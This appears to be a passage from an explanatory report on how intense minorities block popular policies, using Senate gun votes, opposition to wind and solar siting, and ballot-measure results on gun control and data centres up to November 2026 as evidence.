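Democrats in the last two years of their terms were 7.0 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to take the gun-rights side in the first comparison and about 10 points more likely in the second. Republicans did not change. Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, took the gun-rights side in only one of the votes studied. That vote, in 2008, was also the only one held in the last two years of one of his terms.

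Other results fit an electoral explanation. Democrats seeking re-election moved towards the gun-rights side by 8 to 12 points, but the researchers found no such shift among those who were retiring or had won their last election by an exceptionally large margin. The shift appeared only in states with a middling number of gun-magazine subscriptions per person, which the researchers used to measure the size of the gun-rights minority. Democrats had little to fear from supporting gun control in states with few subscribers, such as California and New Jersey.

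The estimates are imprecise. A typical result from the first comparison is compatible with a shift of anywhere from zero to about 15 points, and a typical result from the second with a shift of 1 to 19 points. Few Democrats in the data were retiring or held very safe seats, so seeing no change among them is weak evidence that there was none.

If 20 Democrats are approaching an election when the Senate votes, and each becomes 10 percentage points more likely to take the gun-rights side, the bill loses about two votes. That is enough to decide a close vote, but Republicans were about 42 points more likely than Democrats to take the gun-rights side throughout their terms. The study cannot show how much of this larger difference is due to intense voters, because Republicans' votes would look the same whether they believed in gun rights, followed their party, or feared gun owners in primary elections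 at every stage of their terms.

### The background-check vote of 2013

On 14 December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The following April, the Senate voted on an amendment by Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, that would have extended background checks to sales at gun shows and on the internet. The amendment failed, although polls put support for wider checks at around 90%. In *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation is the victory*, Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2013) argued that it failed because opponents felt more strongly about the issue than supporters did.

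The amendment won a majority in the Senate, with 54 of 100 votes (The Patriot Post, 2013), but it needed 60 because Senate rules let a minority block most legislation. *Firearms vote shows the worst of Washington politics* (2013), a column in I.M. Matters, a publication for American physicians, put part of the blame on these rules. If 51 votes had been enough, the amendment would have passed the Senate, but it would still have needed the approval of the House of Representatives, where Republicans had a majority and could have refused to hold a vote.

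The 60-vote rule was the immediate cause of the defeat, but it does not explain why 46 senators voted against something so popular. Five of them were Democrats. Harry Reid, the majority leader, supported the amendment and voted no only so that he could bring it back later. The other four, Max Baucus, Mark Begich, Heidi Heitkamp and Mark Pryor, came from Montana, Alaska, North Dakota and Arkansas, where many people own guns. Baucus, Begich and Pryor held seats up for election in 2014, as the theory would predict, but Heitkamp did not face voters until 2018. The Nation's *Shame on the Senate* quotes her as saying that the debate should be about people's minds rather than the things they hold.

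If all five had voted yes, the amendment would have had 59 votes, one short of the 60 it needed, so pressure on Democrats near re-election cannot by itself explain the defeat. The outcome also depended on the 41 Republicans who voted no, and the study of election timing cannot reveal Republicans' motives.

An account in The Intercept (2022) of the mood in Reid's office describes senators who opposed the amendment and had little reason to expect political damage. They could go from meetings with bereaved parents to fundraisers where people praised them and gave them money for standing firm. The account is hostile to those senators, but it fits the theory's prediction that few supporters of the amendment would desert a senator for opposing it, while its opponents would reward him. It also suggests that the reward came from donors and party activists as well as voters.

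Older evidence suggests that local majorities were not the obstacle to gun permits. In the surveys of 1972 to 1977 that Smith broke down by type of community, opposition to permits was below half everywhere, and even in open country it ranged from 35% to 44%. The community types are broad, so some rural states could still have had majorities against permits. On the general question of gun rights versus gun control, Pew Research Center's *Gun Rights Proponents More Politically Active* (2013) shows that rural residents in the January 2013 survey put gun rights first by 60% to 37%, while urban residents put gun control first by 57% to 37%. Because each state has two senators regardless of population, rural opinion can count for more in the Senate than in a national poll. A senator from a rural state could therefore share his voters' general outlook on guns while opposing a rule that most of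 them favoured.

People's views on a specific rule can differ from their general outlook on guns, which makes the 90% figure harder to interpret. If 90% of Americans favour wider background checks and 45% put gun rights first, then at least 35% hold both views. Some of these people may vote on gun policy and rely on a gun-rights group to tell them which senators are on their side. A senator who supported the amendment could then lose the votes of people who agreed with it, because they saw his vote as a sign that he would support stricter laws later. A poll that asked only about the amendment would count these people as supporters.

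Question wording can also enlarge or shrink a majority. Support for permits was 74% in a 2010 survey but 57% in Schuman's 2011 survey, which reminded people of the argument about owners' rights. The reminder may explain some of the gap, although the surveys also reached people in different ways. The size of the majority is therefore uncertain, but the 17-point gap does not show that people whose answers depend on the wording hardly care about the issue. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports 27 experiments in which randomly chosen halves of a sample heard different versions of a question. People who called an issue important or felt strongly about it were generally no less affected by the changes than anyone else.

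*Gun Control and Opinion Measurement*, a study of how both sides use polls as weapons, argues that the gun lobby is closer to public opinion among people for whom strict gun control is a priority issue. This may be true of handgun bans, which most Americans oppose. But it doesn't explain well why background checks fail in Congress, because support for them is so high that a majority would remain even if the wording of poll questions had a large effect.

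Party is the strongest alternative to intensity as an explanation. *What Americans Think About Gun Control* examined attitudes from 1972 to 2016 using the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. It found that party was not a robust predictor of people's views on gun control, that the parties' voters had diverged only partly and recently, and that deadlock reflected divisions among politicians more than among the public. This is consistent with Republican senators' steady opposition. But the two explanations can overlap, since parties may take firm positions on guns because their donors, volunteers and primary voters care most about the issue. Legislators may also have misjudged what their voters wanted (see the later section on letters and donations).

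### New gun-safety groups and the law of 2022

Supporters of gun control had rallied after earlier shootings without lasting effect. Kohut wrote in *Gore, Bush and Guns* (2000) that after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, significant numbers of people in national polls named gun control, unprompted, as the country's top issue for the first time. The issue looked likely to help Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for president, but a Gallup poll the next spring found that 43% thought his opponent, George W. Bush, would handle it better, compared with 37% for Gore. Bush did better among the many voters who wanted some new rules but still worried about owners' rights.

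After Sandy Hook, campaigners built organisations that could keep working after news coverage faded. Shannon Watts founded Moms Demand Action the day after the shooting, and in 2014 it joined a group of mayors to form Everytown for Gun Safety. These groups gave volunteers local chapters and regular tasks, such as attending hearings. About five years after the shooting, The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, reported that the movement had made large gains in money and volunteers. Goss told the site that gun-rights groups still had the advantage of long experience and strong ties among members.

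Signs of a change had appeared much earlier, within weeks of the Senate vote. In a survey in early May 2013, Drake reports, supporters of gun control were nearly as likely as gun-rights supporters to have contacted an official in the previous six months. But 12% of the gun-rights group had given money, compared with 3% of the gun-control group. The gun-rights group was also more likely to say they would not vote for a candidate who disagreed with them on guns, even if they agreed on most other things (41% compared with 31%). If the groups were about the same size as in January, 18 of every 100 Americans were gun-rights supporters who said this, and 16 were gun-control supporters who did. By this measure, support for gun control was not shallow. But people often misjudge what would change their vote, and saying they would desert a candidate takes much less commitment than donating.

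In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act despite opposition from the NRA. The Senate vote was 65 to 33, with 15 Republicans in favour. The law added checks on buyers under 21 and funded state programmes that let courts remove guns from dangerous people. It also extended a ban on gun purchases by people convicted of domestic-violence misdemeanours. *The Senate's Ill-Considered Gun Bill* (AllSides, 2022), a hostile commentary, notes that the ban would cover violence in "a continuing serious relationship of a romantic or intimate nature", but would lapse after five years without a new offence.

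The law shows that intense opposition does not block every gun rule. Uvalde, stronger gun-safety groups and the NRA's financial and legal troubles could each have contributed to its passage, but one law is not enough to separate their effects. The law's contents probably mattered too, since it placed few burdens on most adult gun owners and left out the most popular proposal of 2013, background checks on all private sales.

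The timing of elections may also have helped. Of the 15 Republican senators seeking re-election that November, only Lisa Murkowski and Todd Young (13%) voted for the law. Of the other 35, 13 (37%) did, including four who were retiring. With so few senators, the difference could easily reflect their individual views. But it suggests that Republicans too may have worried about gun voters, even though the study of earlier votes found no change in Republicans' behaviour before elections.

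By October 2026 the issue had again become less important to many of the voters who support stricter laws. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 45% of registered voters considered gun policy very important to their vote in that year's congressional elections, which ranked it tenth of the 16 issues in the survey. The figure was 54% among voters who preferred Republican candidates and 40% among those who preferred Democrats. Guns had become considerably less important to the Democratic group since 2022. Importance ratings are a poor guide to whether one issue would change someone's vote, and not all Republicans oppose gun control. Still, supporters of a new federal law would want the issue to matter more to Democratic voters than to Republican ones, and the survey found the opposite.

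Party loyalty may also have changed how gun voters exert influence. A gun owner who votes Republican for many other reasons cannot threaten to withdraw his vote from a Democratic senator, but he can still vote against a Republican senator in a primary. Republicans have since won the seats of all four Democrats who opposed the 2013 amendment on its merits. Fewer Democrats now need to win over gun-rights voters in general elections, so the shift that Bouton and colleagues measured up to 2012 may now affect fewer votes. The pressure on Republicans may not have weakened.

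## How do a few opponents stop wind and solar projects that most people favour?

People who live beside a wind farm see and hear the turbines and may worry about the value of their homes. Everyone else gets slightly cleaner air and a tiny reduction in climate change. Harms concentrated on a few people and benefits spread across many tend to produce an intense minority. Unlike gun owners, these neighbours all live in one place, and a local council often decides whether the project goes ahead. The council might reject a wind farm because a few neighbours fought it, or because most of the people it represents did not want it.

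### The social gap

In the early 2000s about 80% of people in the United Kingdom supported wind energy, but only a quarter of the wind capacity under contract had come into service. Bell, Gray and Haggett (2005), in *The 'Social Gap' in Wind Farm Siting Decisions*, called this mismatch between high support in polls and low success in planning the social gap. They distinguished it from the individual gap, which exists when one person favours wind power in general but fights a particular wind farm. A country can have a social gap without any individual gaps if the people who block projects are not the ones who favour wind power.

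The size of the gap depends on the measure. Bell, Gray and colleagues (2013), in *Re-visiting the 'Social Gap'*, found that planning authorities approved more than half of the onshore wind applications they decided between 2004 and 2010. Over the same years, developers submitted 854 applications but built only 201 wind farms, equal to 23.5% of the number of applications. Some of the unbuilt projects may have opened after 2010, and developers may have dropped others for reasons unrelated to opposition.

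National surveys in those years still put support at about 80%, and about half of respondents said they strongly favoured wind energy. As with gun permits, strong feelings in a survey do not show that people would act on them. Aitken (2010), in *Why We Still Don't Understand the Social Aspects of Wind Power*, complained that researchers who cited such polls rarely discussed who commissioned them or how the pollsters worded the questions.

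Bell and colleagues offered three explanations for the gap. One, which they called a democratic deficit, is that a vocal minority controls the decision. A developer typically chooses a site, announces it and defends it against criticism, which encourages people to object. Supporters also have more reason to free ride on others' efforts. A neighbour who writes to object might save the view from her own window, while a supporter's letter could at best add one wind farm to a global effort against climate change.

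In a 1994 consultation at Carno, in central Wales, 47 people objected to a proposed wind farm and 40 supported it. A few months later, researchers surveyed residents a few miles away about an existing wind farm there and found 74% in favour and 23% against. If the consultation had matched the survey, its 87 responses would have split about 66 to 21 in favour. But people often object less to wind farms once they are built, so the survey may have understated opposition to the proposed one. The Carno project also received permission despite the objections.

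Another explanation is qualified support. Some people may favour wind power only if it stays away from certain landscapes or does not kill too many birds, and polls seldom ask about such conditions. The Campaign to Protect Rural England, a conservation charity, welcomes renewable energy provided that it does not damage the countryside. People with this view can oppose turbines on an unspoilt ridge without contradicting themselves. If many people hold such views, the 80% figure overstates support for actual projects.

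Maarten Wolsink, a Dutch researcher whom Bell and colleagues cite, concluded that NIMBYism (from "not in my backyard") exists but has very limited importance, although it is the most common explanation for local opposition. According to this explanation, residents of each valley want the country to have wind farms but prefer them in another valley, so if they all get their way, nobody builds any. Such self-interest is hard to measure, because opponents motivated by it will probably talk about birds and landscapes in public.

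In 2013 Bell and colleagues recognised that their list had combined two separate questions, what people think and who has the power to decide. In the vocal-minority explanation, a few opponents have the power. In the other two, most local people oppose the project, on principle or out of self-interest, and get what they want. Bell and colleagues also added "place-protectors", who oppose a wind farm because of what a particular place means to them.

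The remedy also depends on the source of the opposition. If a vocal minority dominates the debate, a survey of residents could help planners give more weight to the majority's views. People who support wind and solar only under certain conditions might accept a different site. Self-interested neighbours might accept compensation, although an offer made after a dispute has begun can look like a bribe. Compensation would probably be less persuasive to people who want to protect a place they care about.

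### Ontario's natural experiment

Planning figures cannot show whether a politician loses votes because of angry neighbours. Comparing places with and without turbines is unreliable, because developers may avoid communities that are likely to resist. Stokes (2015) avoided this problem in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, a study of the Canadian province of Ontario. She wrote it as a thesis and published it as a journal article in 2016.

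In 2009 Ontario's Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act. It expanded a scheme that paid developers a fixed price for renewable electricity, and it took away municipalities' power to refuse projects. Because the price was the same everywhere, developers earned most where the wind was strongest. Seventy-eight municipalities passed resolutions against turbines, but these had no legal effect, and the only onshore project that failed between 2006 and 2012 did so for financial reasons. The case is therefore a natural experiment, because wind speed largely determined which voters got turbines, much as if a researcher had chosen them by lot.

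Stokes located 65 large projects with 2,753 proposed or working turbines. She matched them to the results of the 2003, 2007 and 2011 provincial elections in 6,186 precincts averaging 350 voters each. All the precincts were in the 26 of 107 districts where developers had proposed wind farms, so the study excluded Toronto and other big cities. By 2011, 184 precincts had at least a proposal and 52 had a working turbine.

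She first compared how the Liberal vote changed in precincts with and without turbines. The Liberals lost an extra 4 to 5 percentage points where a turbine was proposed and 8 to 10 points where one was operating. This method assumes that the Liberal vote would otherwise have changed equally in both groups, as it roughly had between 2003 and 2007.

Her second method, which did not need that assumption, used wind strength to predict where developers would propose turbines. She compared 354 precincts within 3 km of a proposal with 354 similar precincts and estimated that the Liberals lost about 8 points. Using the same method, she found no significant effect on the 2003 vote, which suggests that the loss did not just reflect a long-standing dislike of the Liberals in windy places.

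The losses extended to precincts 3 km from a turbine and disappeared at 4 km. Turnout rose by about 2 points where a turbine was proposed, so opponents brought some new voters to the polls, but Stokes attributes most of the effect to existing voters who changed sides. Within 3 km of a turbine, the federal Liberal Party, which had no control over the policy, lost only 1 to 2 points, which suggests that most of these voters knew which government was responsible.

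Stokes estimates that the Liberals lost about 6,050 votes because of turbines in 2011, or roughly 230 per district in the study. She notes that this may not have changed the result in any district. But the Liberals fell one seat short of a majority, newspapers blamed rural anger about turbines, and the government froze the wind policy in 2012. In a 2010 poll, 90% of Ontarians had supported wind energy in their region. Stokes concludes that a small, concentrated group gave politicians a reason to abandon a policy that most people wanted.

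There is strong evidence that the Liberals lost votes, but it is less certain that this loss led to the freeze. Both rival parties had promised to end the fixed-price scheme, and a minority government needs some support from its rivals. The study also could not measure any votes the Liberals gained in cities because of their climate policy. Some of the 90% may have been qualified supporters, who liked wind energy but objected to a law that overruled their council.

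Most people near the turbines did not change how they voted. About 170 people voted in a typical precinct, so a 10-point loss amounts to 17 votes. The other voters may have liked the turbines, or disliked them but cared more about something else.

### How often wind projects meet opposition

*Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,184 wind projects in the United States and 231 in Canada from 2000 to 2016. Students read almost 36,000 newspaper articles and recorded whether each one described a protest, a lawsuit, an attempt to block a project through legislation or permits, or a hostile letter to the editor. Two students coded each article, and a third settled disagreements. A project counted as opposed only if at least three articles described opposition to it, and complaints about noise alone did not count.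 Ontario had an unusually large number of disputes.

By this measure, 17% of US projects and 18% of Canadian projects faced opposition. The US rate rose from 13% in 2000–2008 to 19% in 2009–2016, while the Canadian rate rose from 8% to 21%.

Few people took part in the protests. Where newspapers reported attendance, the median was 23 people in the United States and 34 in Canada. These figures leave out residents who opposed a project but stayed at home. Opponents also went to court over 68% of the opposed US projects, and a lawsuit may need only one plaintiff and a lawyer.

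Larger projects were more likely to face opposition in both countries, as were those with taller turbines in the United States. Opposition also varied by region, reaching 31% of projects in the north-eastern United States and 37% in Ontario. In the United States, the areas around opposed projects were 89% white on average, compared with 81% for other projects. In Canada, opposed projects were in richer areas, with median household incomes of $73,000 compared with $67,000. Residents with more money and political experience can fight a project more easily, so these patterns may partly reflect that ability as well as how much people cared. Newspapers may also report more on disputes in such places.

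The US rate is probably too low for all proposed projects, because the data favoured projects close to completion. Stokes and colleagues found 25 more opposed projects in another source, and developers had cancelled all but one. They also cite a study of 53 proposed wind farms in the western United States, which found some public opposition to 36% but protests against only 8%.

### Why turbines did not cost US incumbents votes

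Urpelainen and Zhang (2016), in *Electoral Backlash or Positive Reinforcement?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to the Ontario study. They examined elections to the US House of Representatives between 2003 and 2012 in 287 districts across 25 states. Like Stokes, they relied on differences in wind between places. As turbines became cheaper, windy districts gained them faster than other districts in the same state, for reasons that should have had little to do with local politics.

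Urpelainen and Zhang estimate that every 100 megawatts of wind capacity raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.7 percentage points and lowered the Republican share by about 2.1. Incumbents as a whole neither gained nor lost. Representatives of districts with more turbines also voted for environmental laws more often, mainly because these districts elected more Democrats. Urpelainen and Zhang suggest that turbines bring jobs, rents and business to people who then support the party that favours renewable energy.

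The Democratic gain depends heavily on the statistical method. A simpler comparison, which did not use wind strength, found a gain of only 0.3 points per 100 megawatts, too small to distinguish from zero. Urpelainen and Zhang argue that this comparison understates the effect because turbine sites are not chosen at random. But their preferred method would overstate the turbines' effect if something else was moving windy districts towards the Democrats. They checked trends in income, education and employment and found no sign of this. Neither method found a clear effect on incumbents, although the data are also consistent with a loss of about one point per 100 megawatts.

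Oksan Bayulgen and three colleagues studied elections in Minnesota between 2008 and 2018. Incumbents of both parties did better where developers had built turbines, according to UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news site. Urpelainen and Zhang, by contrast, found gains for Democrats and losses for Republicans.

The Ontario and US results can both be right, because they describe areas of very different sizes. Suppose a US district has 250,000 voters, 5,000 of whom live within 3 km of a turbine. If the party that favours wind power loses 10 points among these neighbours, it loses 500 votes. If it gains half a point among the other 245,000 because of new jobs and tax revenue, it gains 1,225 votes, for a net gain of 725. Urpelainen and Zhang's district totals would show only the net gain. Stokes compared precincts within the same group of districts, so a gain that all the precincts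 shared would not have appeared in her results. Urpelainen and Zhang write that their findings do not contradict hers.

Payments to landowners probably do not explain the difference, since developers paid farmers in Ontario as well. Such payments also go to the person with the turbine on his land, not to neighbours who can see it. Sharing the money more widely may help. In the US data, the community had some ownership of 19% of opposed projects and 28% of the others. But communities may be more likely to invest in projects they already wanted.

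Party helps explain who gained and lost votes. Ontario's Liberals were responsible for the wind policy and both rival parties opposed it, so angry voters could turn to either. In the United States, people who earned money from wind power had a reason to support Democrats, who generally voted for renewable energy while Republicans voted against it. Party explains local opposition in the United States much less well. Stokes and colleagues found no link between an area's Republican vote and opposition to wind projects, and Huang and Kahn (2023) found that Republican areas were more likely than progressive ones to issue permits for connecting projects to the grid.

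Institutions probably explain more. Ontario's government had imposed the turbines, so people living near them voted against it and largely spared the federal Liberals. In the US, counties often make these decisions and members of Congress do not, so it is unsurprising that voters did not blame House incumbents either. Counties' power to refuse may also keep the most unpopular projects from being built, leaving turbines mainly in places that tolerate them. County elections would be a better comparison with Ontario's provincial elections. In *Not in My Backyard?*, a Journal of Politics summary of their article, Urpelainen and Zhang ask whether local politicians lose support over such projects while those at higher levels benefit.

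### Local restrictions and cancelled projects

Webb and Norman (2026), in *Opposition to Renewable Energy Facilities in the United States*, a report for Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, found at least 888 state and local restrictions on renewable energy and 567 projects that had faced significant local opposition by the end of 2025. Local governments adopted 865 of the restrictions, according to the Sabin Center's *Widespread Local Opposition, Often Driven by Misinformation, Continues to Hamper Renewable Energy*. Wind was the sole target of 416 restrictions and solar of 294, but more of the contested projects involved solar (322) than wind (217). Developers have cancelled about 40% of the contested projects, though not always because of the opposition.

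The totals have risen quickly. MIT Renewable Energy's *Mapping Resistance* (2023) reports that the May 2023 edition listed 228 local restrictions and 293 contested projects. Part of the increase comes from older rules that the researchers had missed and later found. They also see signs that governments are adopting new restrictions more slowly, especially in states such as Michigan that have made it easier to get projects approved. The Sabin Center has a stake in these disputes because it helps residents who support renewable projects find free lawyers.

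The 40% cancellation rate applies only to projects that somebody fought. Data on completed projects have the opposite bias, because they leave out the ones that opponents stopped. In a study of 686 large solar facilities that began operating in 2022 and 2023, 56% had met little or no conflict and 19% had met a lot (UMass Amherst, 2026). More broadly, the Sabin Center (2025) reports that at least 30% of large wind and solar projects between 2018 and 2023 were cancelled during siting, largely because of community opposition, local ordinances and zoning. Most solar farms that get built may therefore meet little conflict, even though opponents and local rules stop many others.

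The solar study also found less conflict where states rather than local governments issued the permits. This could mean that states handle disputes better, or that residents see less point in attending a hearing when their own council has no say. Ontario's experience suggests that removing a local veto can move the conflict to the next election.

A local restriction saves opponents the effort of fighting each project. Many of these rules set a minimum distance, or setback, between a turbine and the nearest house or property line. A large enough setback can exclude wind farms from a whole county. Once the rule is in force, a developer must persuade the county to change it before proposing a project.

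### A local minority or a local majority?

A county board that adopts such a rule may be giving in to two dozen people at a hearing, or it may be doing what most of its voters want. Finding out which requires a local poll, because national surveys, as Stokes points out, include too few people who live near projects. Of the local studies she reviewed, some found that people near turbines were less favourable than other people, some found them more favourable, and some found little difference.

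The answer can also depend on where the boundary lies. The figures below are for an invented county where a developer wants to build a wind farm.

| Area | Adults | Opposed | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Township within 3 km of the site | 1,000 | 650 | 65% |
| Rest of the county | 19,000 | 4,750 | 25% |
| Whole county | 20,000 | 5,400 | 27% |

If the township decides and refuses permission, a local majority has won, and moving the decision up to the county could change the outcome. Moving it would make no difference if the county board already decides and refuses because it fears the same 650 people, who have then won as an intense minority.

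The evidence does not settle which case is more common. The Carno survey suggests that opponents were a minority, but it covered a different wind farm. The resolutions of 78 Ontario municipalities could reflect local majorities or well-organised groups, and so could small protests.

Fossil fuel interests may also help a few opponents win. Stokes and colleagues cite investigations suggesting that fossil fuel companies have indirectly funded, through think tanks, many of the small US groups that oppose wind projects. The Sabin Center says that the industry and its supporters often spread false claims about renewable energy. But larger projects and taller turbines attracted more opposition, which suggests that many opponents were reacting to the turbines themselves.

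A direct vote on a project would show whether most of the residents who voted supported it. Bell and colleagues mention one in the United Kingdom, in which residents backed a wind farm on a moderate turnout.

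## Does the majority win when voters decide the question directly?

A ballot measure is a proposed law or local rule that citizens vote on directly. Ballot measures are a useful way to test the intensity explanation because voters can decide one issue separately, rather than choosing between candidates who each hold positions on many issues. A voter who cares mostly about taxes can choose a governor based on taxes and still vote for background checks on the same ballot.

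Many voters choose a candidate and vote against that candidate's position on a ballot measure. *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results* (Byrne, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nevadans elected Aaron Ford governor with 51.5% of the vote and gave 62.4% to a voter-identification rule that he opposed. If the same people voted in both contests, at least 13.9% of them voted for Ford and against his position on the rule.

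Each vote on a ballot measure counts once, however strongly the voter feels. People who care intensely can gain extra influence only by turning out, campaigning, or getting a measure onto the ballot.

A small minority has much less power through turnout than through the threat to desert a legislator. Suppose 70 of every 100 adults favour a rule and 30 oppose it. If half the supporters vote, they cast 35 votes, and the opponents lose even if all 30 vote. The break-even condition is the same as before, with turnout in place of desertion, but turnout can't exceed 100%. When half the majority votes, the minority can turn out at no more than twice that rate, so it must include more than a third of adults to win. When only a tenth of the majority votes, as might happen in a special election on one local question, a minority of just over 9% of adults could win.

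A popular law that intense opponents have blocked in a legislature should pass in a direct vote at a general election, when most voters have turned out for other reasons. If it fails there too, the majority in opinion polls was probably smaller than it looked. If it passes, the result is harder to interpret, because a direct vote also bypasses district boundaries, supermajority rules and the lobbying of legislators, any of which could have been the obstacle.

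### How gun measures did against their polls

Between 2014 and 2016, voters in four Democratic-leaning states voted on measures to require background checks on more gun sales, an idea that 80% to 90% of Americans favour in national polls. The Democratic pollster Mark Mellman reports in *Polls vs. initiative results* that the yes vote ranged from 48% to 63% and that three of the four measures passed.

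Washington voted first, in 2014, on Initiative 594, which extended background checks to private gun sales. In an April Elway poll, 72% were inclined to vote for it, according to a report in a gun-rights magazine (Workman, 2014, *Elway poll shows winning support for dueling WA initiatives*). It received 59% in November (Washington Secretary of State, 2014, *November 4, 2014 General Election Results*). Initiative 591, a rival measure from the gun-rights side, would have stopped the state from requiring checks beyond a national standard. It had 55% support in the same April poll and received 45% of the vote.

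In early October 2016, a newspaper poll of 800 likely Nevada voters found 58% in favour of a background-check measure. A later poll found 54%, according to *Nevada Poll*, an article in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom. The measure passed by less than one percentage point. On the same day, Maine voters rejected a similar measure by 52% to 48%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun-control initiatives pass in West Coast states. Why not in Maine?* Fortune's *4 Gun Control Measures Are Expected to Pass on Tuesday* (2016) had reported that polls showed the Maine measure winning. In 2022, Oregon voters narrowly approved a law requiring a permit and safety training to buy a gun. The law also banned magazines holding more than ten rounds, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote against permits.

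| Measure | Support in polls | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| Washington 2014, background checks | 72% (state, April) | 59% |
| Washington 2014, limit on background checks | 55% (state, April) | 45% |
| Nevada 2016, background checks | 58%, then 54% (state, October) | Just over 50% |
| Maine 2016, background checks | 80–90% (national, on the general idea) | 48% |
| Oregon 2022, permits and magazine limit | 57% and 74% (national, on permits, 2010–11) | 51% |

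Later votes went better for gun control. In November 2025 Maine voters approved a red-flag law, which lets family members ask a judge to have a dangerous relative's guns temporarily removed. NEPM's *Mainers pass Question 2, enacting red-flag gun law* (2025) reported that the yes side led by 58% to 41% with about half the votes counted. The governor and the state's main gun-rights group had opposed the law, but early returns showed support in rural precincts in nearly every county. The vote came two years after a mass shooting in Lewiston, the deadliest in the state's history, so it does not show how the same law would have done in 2016.

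In November 2026, Massachusetts voters decided whether to keep a 2024 gun law that requires serial numbers on all guns and widens the state's red-flag rules. Boston 25 News' *9 Mass. ballot question results* (2026) reports that roughly two-thirds voted to keep it.

The record partly supports the intensity explanation. Washington and Nevada use a procedure that sends a citizens' proposal to the legislature before it goes to the voters, so legislators could have passed the background-check laws themselves but did not. In Maine, gun-rights activists had long had strong influence in the legislature. Voters in all three states eventually bypassed their legislatures and approved a gun law. But if 85% of voters had really wanted background checks, none of these contests would have been close.

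Washington's results also suggest that some legislators who oppose background checks are following local opinion. The measure won by almost 390,000 votes statewide but lost in many rural counties, by 64% to 36% in Douglas County and by 67% to 33% in Columbia County. A representative from Douglas County who voted against background checks in 2014 would have sided with most of the county's voters. Smith's surveys from the 1970s, by contrast, had found no type of community in which most people opposed gun permits.

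### Why the votes fell short of the polls

Unequal turnout cannot account for most of the gap. Suppose 85 of every 100 adults in Nevada favoured background checks and 60 of the 100 voted. An even result would need 30 no votes. Even if all 15 opponents voted, at least half the no votes would have come from people who had told pollsters they favoured the checks. The October polls also covered likely voters, which excluded most people who would stay at home, yet support was still much lower than in national surveys of the general idea.

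Supporters in Washington seem to have been at least as committed as opponents. In a poll published by Center for American Progress Action, an advocacy group that favours gun control, nine in ten of the measure's supporters who had yet to vote were certain of their choice, compared with three in four opponents. About a third of all respondents said the measure made them more likely to vote. But many of the less certain supporters may have changed sides before the poll.

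Money does not explain the shortfall. Supporters of gun control outspent opponents in all four states that voted on gun measures in 2016, but still lost in Maine (Fortune, 2016). Spending was more even in Massachusetts, where the law won easily. NEPM's *What you need to know about Question 9* (2026) reports $366,000 spent for the law and, since 2024, $436,000 against it. However, opponents of a measure may get more from each dollar because they only have to raise doubts about it.

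Wording probably matters more. Pollsters typically ask whether people would support background checks on "all potential gun buyers". The question on Nevada's ballot was whether to amend a numbered chapter of state law to prohibit, "except in certain circumstances", a transfer between two people unless a licensed dealer first ran a check. Mellman, who advised the campaign for the Nevada measure, tested several versions of ballot language that lawyers had drafted to describe the same measure, and support varied by 25 points across the versions.

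Mellman also blames the opposing campaign. Its advertisements claimed that lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip would make the owner a criminal, although the measure exempted such loans. He had warned his clients that they would lose if people voted to express their identity, because more than half of Nevada's voters were gun owners, Republicans or both. He had an interest in the result and in defending the accuracy of issue polls, but readers can easily check his account of the wording against the ballot.

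The NRA's lobbying arm interprets the same results differently. NRA-ILA (2023) cites New York Times articles by Margot Sanger-Katz and Nate Cohn to argue that support for gun control weakens once people hear the details, and that Americans are divided on background checks for private sales.

The two accounts are more similar than they look. A ballot text describes exceptions and penalties that a poll question leaves out, and some people who like the general idea may have good reasons to dislike the law. Others may have found the text confusing and voted no to be safe. Krosnick and Schuman's experiments on wording suggest that neither group's views need be shallow. But the April poll in Washington shows that many voters had not yet thought the matter through. With 72% inclined to support one measure and 55% the other, at least 27% were inclined to vote for both, although the two measures contradicted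 each other.

Support can also fall sharply on issues where no group of citizens resembles gun owners. Mellman points to the labelling of genetically modified food, which 89% to 95% of people favour in polls. Washington voters rejected a labelling law after a campaign that criticised it for exempting some foods. Support for the gun-rights measure in Washington fell almost as far as support for background checks did. A drop of 10 or 15 points between an early poll and the vote is therefore poor evidence of an intense minority. Support may fall simply because voters hear both sides.

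A majority that wins the vote may still not get its policy. After Nevada's measure passed, the state's attorney general said it could not be enforced (Ballotpedia, *Nevada Background Checks for Gun Purchases, Question 1 (2016)*).

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten US states decided dozens of local measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers used by AI companies and other technology firms. Like wind farms, data centres bring noise and change the landscape for their neighbours, and many people also blame them for higher electricity bills. Planning disputes over wind farms did not settle whether the people who turn up to object speak for most of the local electorate, and these votes provide some evidence on that question.

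Published totals differ because some cover only that day and others cover the whole year. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a count by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, lists 41 measures that day and finds that voters took the restrictive side in 40. A legal analysis in the National Law Review (2026) gives the same figures. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports 46 restrictive results out of 47 because it includes six measures from earlier in the year, all decided restrictively. Officials had scheduled four more votes for December.

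The polling firm Redbud Consulting counted 45 measures on 3 November, 44 of them with restrictive results. According to its *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the firm started with Ballotpedia's list and also used a second national roundup, county election offices and local news reports, which may explain the extra four. Both counts found the same single exception.

The 40 restrictive results were not all bans. Bonatesta's list divides the 41 measures as follows.

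| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, in some places on large sites only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rule, voter-approval rule or financial guarantee | 5 | Approved |
| Advisory question opposing data centres | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory question supporting data centres | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning, new land use or terms for a developer | 6 | Defeated |
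| Review of large developments (Harwood) | 1 | Defeated |

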